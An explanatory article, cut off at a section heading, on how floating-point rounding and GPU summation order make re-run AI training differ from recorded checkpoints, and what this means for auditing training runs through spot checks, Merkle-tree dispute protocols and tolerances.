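# Floating-point nondeterminism and the cost of re-running AI training to verify it

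## Checking a training run by running part of it again

Re-execution is a way to check a claim about how an AI model was trained. The company or laboratory that trained the model (the trainer) keeps a record of the training. An auditor takes part of that record, repeats the computation from the same starting point, and compares the result with the recorded one. If the record is forged, the two results should differ.

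A re-run can differ slightly from the training records even when those records are accurate. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. That order can vary between runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most large-scale training. An auditor who finds a mismatch therefore has to work out whether it came from cheating or from the arithmetic.

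### A training step and the record it leaves

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training adjusts them by repeating one step many thousands of times. The program takes a batch, a small portion of the training data, and runs it through the network. This forward pass produces predictions and a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The backward pass then works out the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally a rule called the optimizer moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

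w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) stands for the weights before step t, g(t) for the gradient on that step's batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move.

Most large models are trained with optimizers that keep information from earlier steps. Adam, a common one, stores two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, so the optimizer's state takes up twice as much space as the weights. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025), a protocol for settling disputes over outsourced training, therefore counts updating this state as part of the training step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state at one step, and the steps between two successive checkpoints form a segment. Anyone with a checkpoint can resume training from it without repeating the earlier steps, so an auditor can check one part of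 the run on its own.

A checkpoint alone is not enough to repeat part of a training run. The auditor also needs the code and the rest of the run's record. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, calls the full record the "training transcript". The transcript consists of the run's settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order the program used them, and the intermediate checkpoints. The seed is the starting value of the program's random number generator. It determines the initial weights and every later random choice, so an auditor with a different seed would be running a different training.

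Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) have published a complete record of this kind in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters (weights) and released the whole dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash, or digital fingerprint, for every step. Ordinary data-loading software distributes the batches differently when the number of GPUs changes, so an auditor with one machine could not reconstruct what data a cluster of 48 had used. Donaghy and colleagues compute the order of the data from only the seed and the lists of data files, so it is the same on any number of machines.

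A trainer can also commit to much of the record before training begins. In *OVIG* (2026), another protocol for checking outsourced training, the parties agree in advance on a binding choice of initial model, dataset, optimizer, loss, batch size and number of steps. Each side can then work out the batch schedule itself. This prevents the trainer from searching afterwards for data that happens to fit a finished model. Shavit suggests the same precaution but sees no obvious way to extend it to online reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training.

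### Spot checks and disputes

Both uses of re-execution rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A trainer who publishes the hash of a checkpoint therefore commits to that checkpoint without revealing it.

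A Merkle tree lets the trainer commit to many checkpoints with a single hash, called the root. The trainer hashes each checkpoint, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until only the root remains. To show later that a particular checkpoint belongs to the tree, the trainer needs only the hashes beside the path from that checkpoint to the root. A tree with 1,024 checkpoints requires ten of these hashes.

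In a spot check, the auditor re-runs a few randomly chosen segments. The choice must come after the trainer has committed to a record of the run, because a trainer who knew it in advance could train those segments honestly and invent the others. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for scientists who check one another's models, the trainer saves each segment's starting checkpoint, list of batches and final weights. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), the trainer puts these into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A random number that did not exist before the root was published, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, then determines which segments are checked. The auditor confirms that each chosen segment belongs to the published root, loads its starting checkpoint, repeats the steps, and measures how far the new final weights are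 from the recorded ones, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

Nguyen and colleagues re-run a short stretch of training from a committed starting point with committed batches, which should reproduce the original except for floating-point noise. They do not compare whole runs that began from different random weights, because those runs produce different but valid models, leaving no single right answer to check against. Their networks had between 100,000 and 500,000 parameters, and OPEN-1B is more than 3,000 times larger than the largest of them, so the experiments demonstrate the procedure but give little idea of the noise in a large run.

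The other use is settling disputes between two parties who have both run the full training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) describe a client who pays a trainer for a model, grows suspicious and asks an auditor to repeat the training on other machines. A judge with very little computing power may have to decide between trainer and auditor, who each build a Merkle tree from checkpoints saved at the same intervals. If the roots match, the audit is over. If they differ, the parties compare the two hashes directly below the root, move into the left half of the tree if the left-hand hashes differ and the right half otherwise, and repeat. Each comparison halves the stretch of training in question, so with 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons find the first checkpoint on which the parties disagree. The judge can then load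 the checkpoint just before it, on which they still agree, re-run that one segment and see whose result matches.

This arrangement holds the auditor accountable as well as the trainer, because the auditor must tie any accusation to a particular place in the run. A trainer who refuses to reveal a requested hash in time fails the audit.

In Arun and colleagues' method, the parties save fewer than 100 checkpoints and send all the hashes at once, because this is faster than halving for so few checkpoints. They then re-run only the disputed stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints, repeating this until a single step remains. With 20 checkpoints in each round, the repeated work is 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on, less than 6 per cent of the original training. Saving and hashing every step from the start would avoid this repetition, but hashing the weights and Adam state of an 8-billion-parameter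 Llama model took the researchers about 15 seconds each time on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. Once the parties have found the step, they narrow the dispute to one operation inside it, such as a single matrix multiplication, which a weak machine can check.

### One changed bit

Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, but not how much they differ. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the H changes one bit of the text, and the hash then begins with 185f8db3 and has no visible resemblance to the first. A checkpoint of one billion 32-bit weights contains 32 billion bits. If rounding flips the last bit of one weight, the hashes differ as completely as if the trainer had used another dataset.

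When the parties search the Merkle tree for their first point of disagreement, they would find the first place where their machines rounded differently, which may come long before any cheating. Srivastava and colleagues say that nondeterminism in training causes the procedure to fail every time. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that an outsider cannot detect tampering with a trained model from a hash mismatch, because an honest re-run would not give identical bits either. That is right for training as most developers now do it, but too strong as a claim about all possible training, since Gensyn built OPEN-1B specifically so that the hashes would match.

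### Floating-point numbers

The differences begin with the way computers store fractions and very large or small numbers. A floating-point number has three parts: a sign, an exponent and a significand (also called the mantissa). Apart from a few special cases, such as numbers extremely close to zero, its value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × significand

where the bias is a fixed offset that allows for negative powers of two, and the significand is a binary fraction of at least 1 and less than 2. Its leading 1 is always there, so the computer stores only the digits after the point. The exponent sets the scale of the number and the significand its precision, much as in scientific notation.

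*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the arithmetic inside NVIDIA's GPUs, lists the layouts of four formats used for AI. The last column of the table follows from the number of significand bits.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.00000012 |
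| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |

BF16 covers the same range as FP32 with far fewer digits. In every format, the distance between neighbouring numbers doubles each time the exponent goes up by one. A result that falls between two neighbouring numbers rounds to the nearer one, and a result exactly halfway rounds to the one whose last bit is 0. Nearly every addition and multiplication in a training run involves this rounding.

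Floating-point addition is not associative because of rounding, so the grouping of the terms can change the sum. Badash and colleagues give an example in FP16 with a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1. Adding from the left, a + b is exactly 0, and 0 + 1 is 1. If b + c is added first, the exact answer is −65503, but FP16 can't represent it. Numbers of this size have the scale 2^15 and only ten stored binary digits after the point, so they lie 2^15 / 2^10 = 32 apart. The nearest available values are −65504 and −65472. The sum rounds to −65504, which is much closer, and adding a then gives 0 instead of 1.

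These are the largest numbers that FP16 can hold, but Srivastava and colleagues give an example with ordinary values, adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in FP32. Starting with the first two numbers gives a total about two millionths larger than starting with the first and third. Rounding both totals to FP16 increases the difference in this case instead of removing it, because the totals fall on either side of a rounding boundary and become 23.390625 and 23.375.

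The IEEE 754 standard prescribes the result of every floating-point addition, so a computer that performs the same additions in the same order gets the same bits each time. Changing the order can change the result, and training involves many sums whose order can change. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices means computing almost 17 million sums of 4,096 products each, and one training step contains many matrix multiplications. An ordinary processor may add the products in a sum one after another. A GPU, as Donaghy and colleagues explain, may split the sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combine the partial sums in a pattern that depends on the hardware.

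### Who wants such checks

Shavit designed his framework for governments that regulate companies at home and for those that want to check whether other states are keeping an agreement. Software built into AI chips occasionally saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory and logs its hash. Trainers keep transcripts of their runs, and states track the supply of chips so that nobody can assemble a hidden stock. An inspector who finds a logged hash asks for the transcript behind it, and re-running some of its segments tests whether the transcript leads to those weights. To protect trade secrets, the trainer at first hands over only hashes, and the re-run takes place on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

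He rejects repeating the whole training run because it would cost as much as the original, trainers would not want to reveal their data, and a cheat might still construct a false transcript that fits. He also expects "hardware-level noise" to make even two repetitions of the same sequence of updates drift apart gradually. His auditor therefore accepts any distance between the recomputed and recorded weights below a small bound ε, rather than requiring equal hashes. The bound depends on the noise and the length of the segment. The scheme cannot work without a value for ε, but he does not give one.

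Interest in international agreements has grown since. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's short guide to its longer report on the subject, starts from the premise that leaders who agree to halt or limit AI development will need to verify that other nations are keeping their word. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rules on computation in data centres are not verifiable today but could become so within a few years of serious effort. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose that the auditor repeat the training between randomly sampled pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. A match would show that the declared computation leads to the declared result, but the auditor would need further tests to establish that the trainer actually carried out that computation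 and did not construct the record some other way.

Commercial clients have a more ordinary reason to check a training run, since many companies now sell training as a service and the buyer sees only the finished model. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an education start-up that pays a provider to fine-tune (further train) a language model with 70 billion parameters on the start-up's teaching material. The provider could stop early and charge for the full run, secretly add data that spreads misinformation, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger.

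All of these auditors have to deal with honest runs that don't match, and they can do so in two ways. The first is to fix the order of every addition and control every other source of variation, so that honest runs agree bit for bit and can be compared by hash. OPEN-1B does this, as does *CertiSum* (2026), a method for training in a 4-bit number format that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and whose proposed uses include training audits. The second is to set a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as honest noise, as Shavit, SciCheck and the earlier proof-of-learning scheme do. Baker and colleagues describe a similar choice between controlling the variation, possibly at significant cost, and modeling it statistically, which works only if the honest variation isn't large enough to hide the signs of cheating.

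## Why the same sum can come out differently on one GPU

The order of additions on a single GPU can change for two reasons, which people often confuse. Parallel threads may race to add to the same total, so the result can vary each time the program runs. Or the program may use an order that changes only when something else does, such as the library version, the shape of the input or the outcome of an automatic speed test.

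### One sum, level by level

A kernel is a program launched on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. The GPU splits the kernel's work among many threads, which run the same instructions on different data. On NVIDIA's chips, 32 threads form a warp and execute instructions together, and up to 1,024 threads form a block. Each block runs from start to finish on one of the GPU's cores (streaming multiprocessors).

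Suppose a kernel has to add 1,048,576 numbers and uses 256 blocks of 256 threads, so that each thread starts with 16 numbers. In a guide to CUB, its library of basic GPU routines, NVIDIA describes the default procedure for such a sum:

1. Each thread adds its own 16 numbers in its registers, the small, fast storage cells that no other thread can use.
2. The 32 threads of a warp combine their subtotals through shuffles, instructions that pass a value directly from one thread to another. Each round halves the number of subtotals, so five rounds leave one per warp.
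3. The eight warps of a block put their subtotals in shared memory, which every thread in the block can read, and combine them into one.
4. A second kernel adds the 256 block subtotals.

The second kernel starts only after the first has finished computing all the subtotals. Within each kernel, threads that finish a stage early wait for the others. The order of the additions therefore doesn't depend on timing, and NVIDIA guarantees the same result, bit for bit, on every run with the same input, launch settings and GPU. Changing the launch settings, for example from 256 threads per block to 128, would change which numbers go into each subtotal and could change the total.

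### The dependence tree

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of a sum as a dependence tree. The leaves are the input numbers, every other node is one floating-point addition, and the root is the total. Trees that differ only in the order of an addition's two inputs are equivalent, because a + b equals b + a even with rounding. Two kernels return the same bits for the same inputs if they have equivalent trees for every output and round in the same places to the same precision.

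Here are the trees for eight numbers, a0 to a7, shared between two threads. In layout A, each thread holds four neighbouring numbers. In layout B, one thread holds the numbers with even indices and the other holds those with odd indices.

```
Layout A                          Layout B

            +                                 +
        /       \                         /       \
       +         +                       +         +
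      / \       / \                     / \       / \
     +   a3    +   a7                  +   a6    +   a7
    / \       / \                     / \       / \
   +   a2    +   a6                  +   a4    +   a5
  / \       / \                     / \       / \
a0   a1   a4   a5                 a0   a2   a1   a3
```

Swapping the two inputs to an addition cannot turn one tree into the other, because a0 is first added to a1 in layout A and to a2 in layout B. Suppose a0 is 2^−15 (about 0.00003), a4 is 1,024, a5 is −1,024 and the rest are zero. In layout A, the right-hand thread adds 1,024 and −1,024 to get 0, the left-hand thread has 2^−15, and the total is 2^−15, which is correct. In layout B, the thread with the even-numbered values adds 2^−15 to 1,024. Neighbouring FP32 numbers just above 1,024 are 2^−13 apart, so this sum rounds back to 1,024. The other thread has −1,024, so the total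 is 0.

Adding n numbers always takes n − 1 additions, but the longest chain of additions that must run one after another depends on the tree. The chain has n − 1 steps if one thread adds everything in sequence, and only log2(n) steps in a balanced tree, where equal-sized groups merge in pairs. GPUs are fast when the chain is short, and there are many ways to shorten it. For example, the shuffles within a warp can start by pairing each thread with its immediate neighbour or with the thread 16 places away, which gives two different balanced trees. Yang and colleagues find that the number of threads, the numbers each thread holds and the number of warps can all change the tree. Loading the next data while the current additions are still running does not change the tree, because the values still reach the same running total in the same order.

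### Atomic additions

A programmer can simplify the last stage of the sum by having every block add its subtotal directly to a single memory cell. With ordinary instructions, two blocks could read the old total at the same moment, and one of their subtotals would be lost. An atomic addition prevents this by reading the cell, adding the subtotal and writing the new total as one indivisible step. This guarantees that every subtotal is included, but it doesn't fix the order in which they are added.

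NVIDIA's *Determinism in Deep Learning* shows a memory cell that contains 1.0 while one warp adds 5.0 and another adds 4.0. Depending on which addition happens first, the cell holds either 6.0 or 5.0 before it reaches 10.0. Small whole numbers need no rounding, so both orders give the same total, but with fractions the totals may differ. The dependence tree for these additions is a chain with its leaves in order of arrival, so it can change from run to run.

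In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) summed each of 100 arrays 10,000 times, using atomic additions to combine the block subtotals. Each array held a million 64-bit (FP64) numbers. The differences from a fixed-order sum followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. When every thread instead added its number directly to the shared cell, the distribution was not normal. The researchers could not explain its shape, because NVIDIA does not publish how its scheduler works. An auditor who wants to model honest noise statistically therefore can't assume that it is normal.

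For a plain sum, atomic additions save little time. Depending on the GPU, the best fixed-order version in these tests ranged from slightly faster to about 5 per cent slower than the version that combined subtotals atomically.

### A thousand identical multiplications

Language models often give different answers to the same question even when their settings should rule out chance. A common explanation is that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, and the result of floating-point addition depends on the order in which numbers are added. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Its program multiplied two random 2,048 by 2,048 matrices of BF16 numbers on a GPU, repeated the multiplication 1,000 times, and got a result identical to the first every time.

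Each multiplication involves about 4.2 million sums of 2,048 products, spread over many threads, with rounding throughout. The test therefore shows that parallel threads and rounding are not enough to make a result vary. There must also be a race, and the usual matrix multiplication kernels have none. A large matrix multiplication has so many outputs that each core can compute whole sums by itself. If a kernel has to split a sum, it can combine the pieces in a fixed order.

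The test repeats one operation with one input shape, within a single program on a single machine. It does not show that another library version would produce the same bits, or that every operation in training gives the same result each time.

### Which training operations repeat

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the forward pass normally contains no atomic additions, but the backward pass often does. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the main case to attention, the operation that lets the network combine information from different positions in a text. Each block handles one portion of the text, but the gradient for any one position needs contributions from many blocks, and by default the blocks add them atomically.

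Races also arise when a program adds numbers to positions given by a list. If a position appears in the list several times, several threads add to the same cell. This can happen when a program computes the gradient of a table lookup. A model keeps a table with one row of numbers for each word or word fragment, and if a word occurs 50 times in a batch, 50 gradients are added to the same row.

PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, a manual page for the widely used neural-network library, lists the operations whose results normally vary between runs. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) adds that the forward pass of attention gives repeatable results in all four versions the library offers, but the backward pass of the three fast versions does not by default. NVIDIA's *Odds and Ends*, a documentation page for its neural-network library cuDNN, lists the routines that use atomic additions.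 The table combines these lists with the account by Qiang and colleagues.

| Operation | Same bits on every run by default? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activation functions, adding a bias | Yes | No long sum |
| Matrix multiplication with unsplit sums | Yes | One block adds all the products for an output |
| Normalization, forward | Yes | The sum usually stays within one block |
| Attention, forward | Yes | The sum usually stays within one block |
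| Attention, backward (fast versions) | No | Many blocks contribute to one gradient |
| Adding to listed positions (scatter_add, index_add) | No | Several values can go to one cell |
| Gradient of a table lookup (gather, index_select) | No | Repeated lookups add to one row |
| Gradient of a convolution, common in image models | Depends on the algorithm | Some cuDNN algorithms use atomic additions |
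| Gradient of max pooling, CTC loss | No | The cuDNN routines use atomic additions |

The lists change between versions. The list in an older PyTorch manual, quoted in the forum thread *Unable to obtain deterministic training*, includes the gradient of embedding_bag, an operation that looks up several table rows and combines them. The current list includes that gradient only when embedding_bag combines the rows by taking their maximum.

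Lists of nondeterministic operations can also be wrong. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran the operations on PyTorch's list 10,000 times on an H100 GPU, with many settings, and saw only nine of them vary. One operation, scatter_reduce, stopped with an error when they requested its documented deterministic version. They also found that variation appeared more often with larger inputs, so agreement between runs in a small test is weak evidence that full-scale training runs will agree.

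A single operation whose result varies between runs can make a whole training run unrepeatable. The same researchers trained a small network on a database of scientific citations 1,000 times, with index_add as the only source of variation. After ten passes through the data, no two of the 1,000 copies had the same weights.

### Where a matrix multiplication cuts its sums

Matrix multiplications account for most of the arithmetic in a transformer. They usually give the same result from run to run, but different kernels can add the terms in different orders. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix gives M × N outputs, each a sum of K products. The order of addition depends on how the kernel splits those K products, not on how it divides up the M × N outputs.

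In a plain matrix multiplication, one block computes a rectangular tile of outputs, adding up all K products for each one. A larger tile gives the block more outputs but doesn't change any of the sums. The number of products the block loads at a time doesn't change them either, because the running total carries over to the next load. Yang and colleagues compiled 6,304 configurations of an FP16 matrix multiplication with different speed settings, and all of them gave the same bits. The result does depend on how many products the tensor core, the GPU's unit for multiplying small matrices, adds before it rounds.

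The plain method leaves much of the GPU idle when there are few outputs. Thinking Machines gives the example of a 1,024 by 1,024 result computed in tiles of 128 by 128. That makes 64 tiles, so only 64 cores have work, however long the sums are. Split-K solves this by cutting the K products into consecutive parts and giving each part to a different block. Each block sums its part starting from zero, and the kernel then merges the subtotals. Eight products cut into two parts give the tree of layout A, whereas the plain method would add all eight in a single chain. Merging can introduce another difference, because some kernels round the subtotals to the output format before adding them.

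Yang and colleagues worked out where cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, splits a sum into parts. They used sums of 576 products that were all zero except for three: 2^−15 at the start, and 1,024 and −1,024 next to each other further along. When the pair was in the same part as 2^−15, the small number was lost to rounding when 1,024 was added, and the output was zero. As they moved the pair along, the output first became 2^−15 when the pair began at position 192, because the pair then cancelled within a separate part. The output returned to zero only when the pair began at position 383, where the next split separated 1,024 from −1,024. The library had therefore split the sum into three parts of 192 products.

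They used experiments like this to write their own kernels that add in the same order as cuBLAS. The new kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit on all but 60 of 110,813 random FP16 shapes on NVIDIA's GB300 GPU. In those 60, cuBLAS had left products out of the sum because of a bug. This is strong evidence that the order of addition, the precision and the places where rounding happens determine the bits of the result, since anything else that affected them should have caused mismatches.

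Unlike split-K, Stream-K cuts the sums in different places for different output tiles, so that all the cores have a similar amount of work. Thinking Machines points out that the result for a row can then depend on the row's position in the matrix.

Split-K and stream-K can both give the same result on every run. In the cuBLAS kernels that Yang and colleagues studied, a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order. Qiang and colleagues see a risk of varying results in both methods, which arises when blocks merge their parts in the order they arrive. They note that large-batch training rarely needs either method because it has enough outputs to keep the GPU busy, so disabling them slows training only slightly.

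### When the software picks another order

cuBLAS decides whether and where to cut from the dimensions of the matrices, using rules that NVIDIA does not publish. Adding rows to a batch can therefore change the order of addition for the rows that were already there. The choice also varies between versions. For sums of 8,648 products on a GB300, Yang and colleagues found a shape that cuBLAS 13.1 cuts into nine parts and cuBLAS 12.8 does not cut at all. A passage of the cuBLAS manual, quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, promises identical bits on every run only for one version of the library, on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of cores.

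An autotuner can change the order of additions even when the software and the machine stay the same. It tries several versions of a kernel, times them on the GPU and keeps the fastest. If two versions are almost equally fast, small variations in timing can determine which one it keeps. According to PyTorch's documentation, cuDNN's optional speed test for convolutions may choose different algorithms on successive runs, even on the same machine. The program keeps the chosen algorithm until it exits, so repeating a convolution 1,000 times within one run would not reveal the problem, but restarting the program might.

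Yang and colleagues counted how many different results an autotuner could produce. They compiled kernels in many configurations, ran them on the same inputs and grouped the configurations whose outputs always matched bit for bit.

| Kernel | Configurations | Groups with different bits |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, FP16 | 6,304 | 1 |
| 16 kinds of sum and similar reductions | 2,304 | 81 |
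| Softmax (turns scores into proportions) | 144 | 4 |
| Layer normalization | 144 | 9 |
| Attention | 2,720 | 266 |

Each of the 16 reductions has about five groups. Attention has far more because the kernel processes the text in sections and rescales its running totals at the end of each one. Each rescaling rounds the totals, so the section length affects the result.

The researchers wrote a program that checks whether compiled kernels have equivalent trees, so that an autotuner can search only kernels that match a chosen reference and avoid changing the bits. Across 51,152 configurations on a GB300, the program never labeled two kernels equivalent when their results differed, although it often separated kernels whose results agreed.

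An auditor re-running the training can reproduce a fixed summation order by using the same library version, GPU model, input shapes and tuning choices as the trainer, if the trainer recorded them. These records don't include the order in which threads arrived in a race, so the trainer has to replace a kernel that has one before training starts.

### How far apart two orders can be

The size of the error depends on the unit roundoff u, which is half the gap between 1 and the next floating-point number. It is 2^−24 for FP32 and 2^−8 for BF16. Rounding the sum of two numbers multiplies the exact answer by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. If a program adds n numbers one after another, the first number passes through n − 1 additions, so its contribution can change by at most about (n − 1)u times its own size. The later numbers pass through fewer. Ignoring terms in u² and higher powers, which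 are tiny as long as n times u is well below 1, this gives

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) · u · (|x1| + |x2| + … + |xn|)

Two summation orders can err in opposite directions, so their results can differ by up to twice this amount. The worst case requires every rounding error to be in the same direction. If roundings go up and down roughly independently, most of them cancel, and the error typically grows with √n instead of n. Adding the numbers in a balanced tree has a much lower worst-case error, because each number passes through only log2(n) additions.

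For n = 4,096, a typical length for the sums in a language model, its square root is 64 and its base-2 logarithm is 12. The table gives the errors as fractions of the sum of absolute values.

| Format of the running total | Worst case, one after another (4,095u) | Typical size (64u) | Worst case, balanced tree (12u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00024 | 0.0000038 | 0.00000072 |
| BF16 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.047 |

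The BF16 worst case would allow an error 16 times as large as all the numbers put together, which is too large to be a useful bound, and the approximation behind the formula no longer holds at that point. Large errors can still happen, though. If a program adds 4,096 ones in sequence with a BF16 running total, the total reaches 256 and stays there. BF16 numbers above 256 are 2 apart, so 257 is exactly halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds back to 256. Every later addition rounds the same way, so the √n estimate fails. Adding the ones in a balanced tree gives exactly 4,096, as does using an FP32 total in any order. Kernels therefore commonly keep the running total in FP32 and round to BF16 at the end.

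Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that, in FP64, the largest relative difference between atomic and fixed-order sums grew with √n for random numbers between 0 and 10, as the estimate suggests. It grew faster for numbers centred on zero, where positive and negative values cancel. The total is then small compared with the sum of absolute values, which sets the scale of the error. Suppose the absolute values of 4,096 numbers add up to 4,096, but the numbers themselves add up to 1. With an FP32 running total, the typical error is about 0.016, or 1.6 per cent of the answer, and the worst-case error is as large as the answer.

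Rounding the total to BF16 at the end removes most of these differences but enlarges the rest, as in the earlier FP16 example. Adding 4,096 positive numbers in two different orders typically gives FP32 totals that differ by a few millionths. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.4 to 0.8 per cent apart, so both totals round to the same BF16 number in all but roughly one case in a thousand. In those cases, the results differ by a whole BF16 step. If a GPU multiplies the same two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices twice, adding in a different order each time, around ten thousand of the 17 million results could therefore differ by up to 0.8 per cent.

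## What changes the result when training is spread over many GPUs

Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, which exchange partial results over a network at every step, often to sum them. Even if every kernel gives repeatable results, the order of the additions depends on the parallel layout, which is how the trainer divides the model and its data among the GPUs.

### Four ways to divide the work

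In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs has a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. All the copies must make the same update, so the GPUs average their gradients at the end of every step.

Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across GPUs, usually inside one machine. If the split divides the K products that are summed to make an output, each GPU computes a subtotal and the GPUs then add the subtotals. This changes the order of addition, just as split-K does within a single GPU.

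Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs, each of which passes its results to the next. Passing results on involves no addition, but the trainer also splits the batch into micro-batches to keep all the GPUs busy. Each GPU adds up the gradients one micro-batch at a time, so changing the micro-batch size changes the subtotals.

Expert parallelism spreads a mixture-of-experts model over the GPUs. In such a model, a small network called the router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of many subnetworks called experts, and the program adds up their results. If two experts score almost equally for a token, a difference in the last bit can make the router switch from one to the other, and the results then differ by much more than rounding error.

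Training programs also often limit the size of the gradient. They add up the squares of its components across all the GPUs, take the square root, and scale the whole gradient down if the result is above a threshold. A changed bit in this total can alter the update to every weight.

### Eight gradients in a ring and in a tree

A collective operation is an exchange among a whole group of GPUs. Gradient averaging typically uses a collective operation called all-reduce, which adds the numbers from all the GPUs and gives each GPU the total. On NVIDIA GPUs, the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library (NCCL) usually runs all-reduce, with the GPUs arranged in a ring or a tree.

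*NCCL Algorithms (Ring/Tree Allreduce)*, a short guide, describes how GPUs add up their gradients in a ring. With eight GPUs, each one divides its gradient into eight chunks and sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the subtotal on. After seven steps, each GPU holds the finished total for one chunk, and seven more steps copy the totals to every GPU. Each GPU sends only 1.75 times the size of its gradient, so rings suit large messages, but the number of steps grows with the number of GPUs. A tree needs fewer steps because the GPUs combine their numbers in pairs, then combine those subtotals in pairs, and so on.

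For a single weight with gradients g0 to g7 on the eight GPUs, the orders are:

```
Ring, chunk starting at GPU 0:
((((((g0 + g1) + g2) + g3) + g4) + g5) + g6) + g7

Ring, chunk starting at GPU 1:
((((((g1 + g2) + g3) + g4) + g5) + g6) + g7) + g0

Tree:
((g0 + g1) + (g2 + g3)) + ((g4 + g5) + (g6 + g7))
```

Suppose g0 is 1, the other seven are 1/256, and the GPUs round every subtotal to BF16.

| Order | Total | Average |
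|---|---|---|
| Ring, starting at GPU 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Ring, starting at GPU 1 | 1.03125 | 0.12890625 |
| Tree | 1.0234375 | 0.1279296875 |
| Exact answer | 1.02734375 | 0.12841796875 |

BF16 numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so 1 + 1/256 falls halfway between two of them and rounds back to 1. The ring that starts at GPU 0, which holds the 1, adds 1/256 seven times, and its total stays at 1. The ring that starts at GPU 1 adds the seven 1/256s first, without error, and rounds only when it adds the 1. FP32 would hold all these totals exactly, but it also rounds when a total has more digits than it can store.

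The two ring results can occur in the same all-reduce, because each chunk starts at a different GPU. A weight's position in the gradient therefore affects the order in which the GPUs' values for it are added, and anything that moves the chunk boundaries can change the result.

All copies of the model stay identical whatever the order of addition, because every GPU receives the same total. Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large language models, has an option to check this at intervals by comparing hashes of the weights, according to Fixstars' *List of Megatron-LM Acceleration Options*. Matching hashes show that the copies within one run agree, but a second run could still give different weights.

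### Which exchanges repeat

Some collective operations only move data between GPUs. All-gather collects pieces from every GPU, broadcast copies one GPU's data to the rest, and all-to-all lets every GPU send different data to each of the others. Given the same inputs, these operations produce the same bits whatever route the data takes. All-reduce and reduce-scatter add values from different GPUs, and reduce-scatter leaves each GPU with one part of the total. Their results repeat exactly only if the order of addition stays the same.

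By default, the order NCCL uses can vary. It has up to nine combinations of algorithm and protocol and uses the one it estimates will be fastest for a given message size, according to a reply in the forum thread *NCCL allreduce in a high performance DGX A100 cluster*. The estimates depend on how the machines are connected. According to a reply in another thread, *Why changing the backends of ddp from NCCL to GLOO*, NCCL's results can vary slightly between runs if the network or the arrangement of the ring changes. Results from Gloo, another library that PyTorch can use for the same operations, may differ from NCCL's.

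Developers disagree about which algorithm to select. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, part of the manual for its Primus training software, selects the ring and labels it deterministic. The reproducibility guide for vime, a reinforcement-learning tool that uses Megatron, also selects the ring. In April 2026, however, the developers of TorchTitan, PyTorch's software for training large models, switched from the ring to the tree. The GitHub user wwwjn (2026) justified the change in *Fix batch invariant mode* by saying that the ring "is not deterministic".

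The sources may disagree because they use the same word to mean different things. The TorchTitan change is for a mode in which the result for one input must not depend on the rest of the batch. A larger batch moves the chunk boundaries in a ring, so the sum for a given number may start at a different GPU. The same ring would still give exactly the same result each time if the layout and message size were unchanged. This explanation is an inference from how rings work.

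### What the trainer has to record

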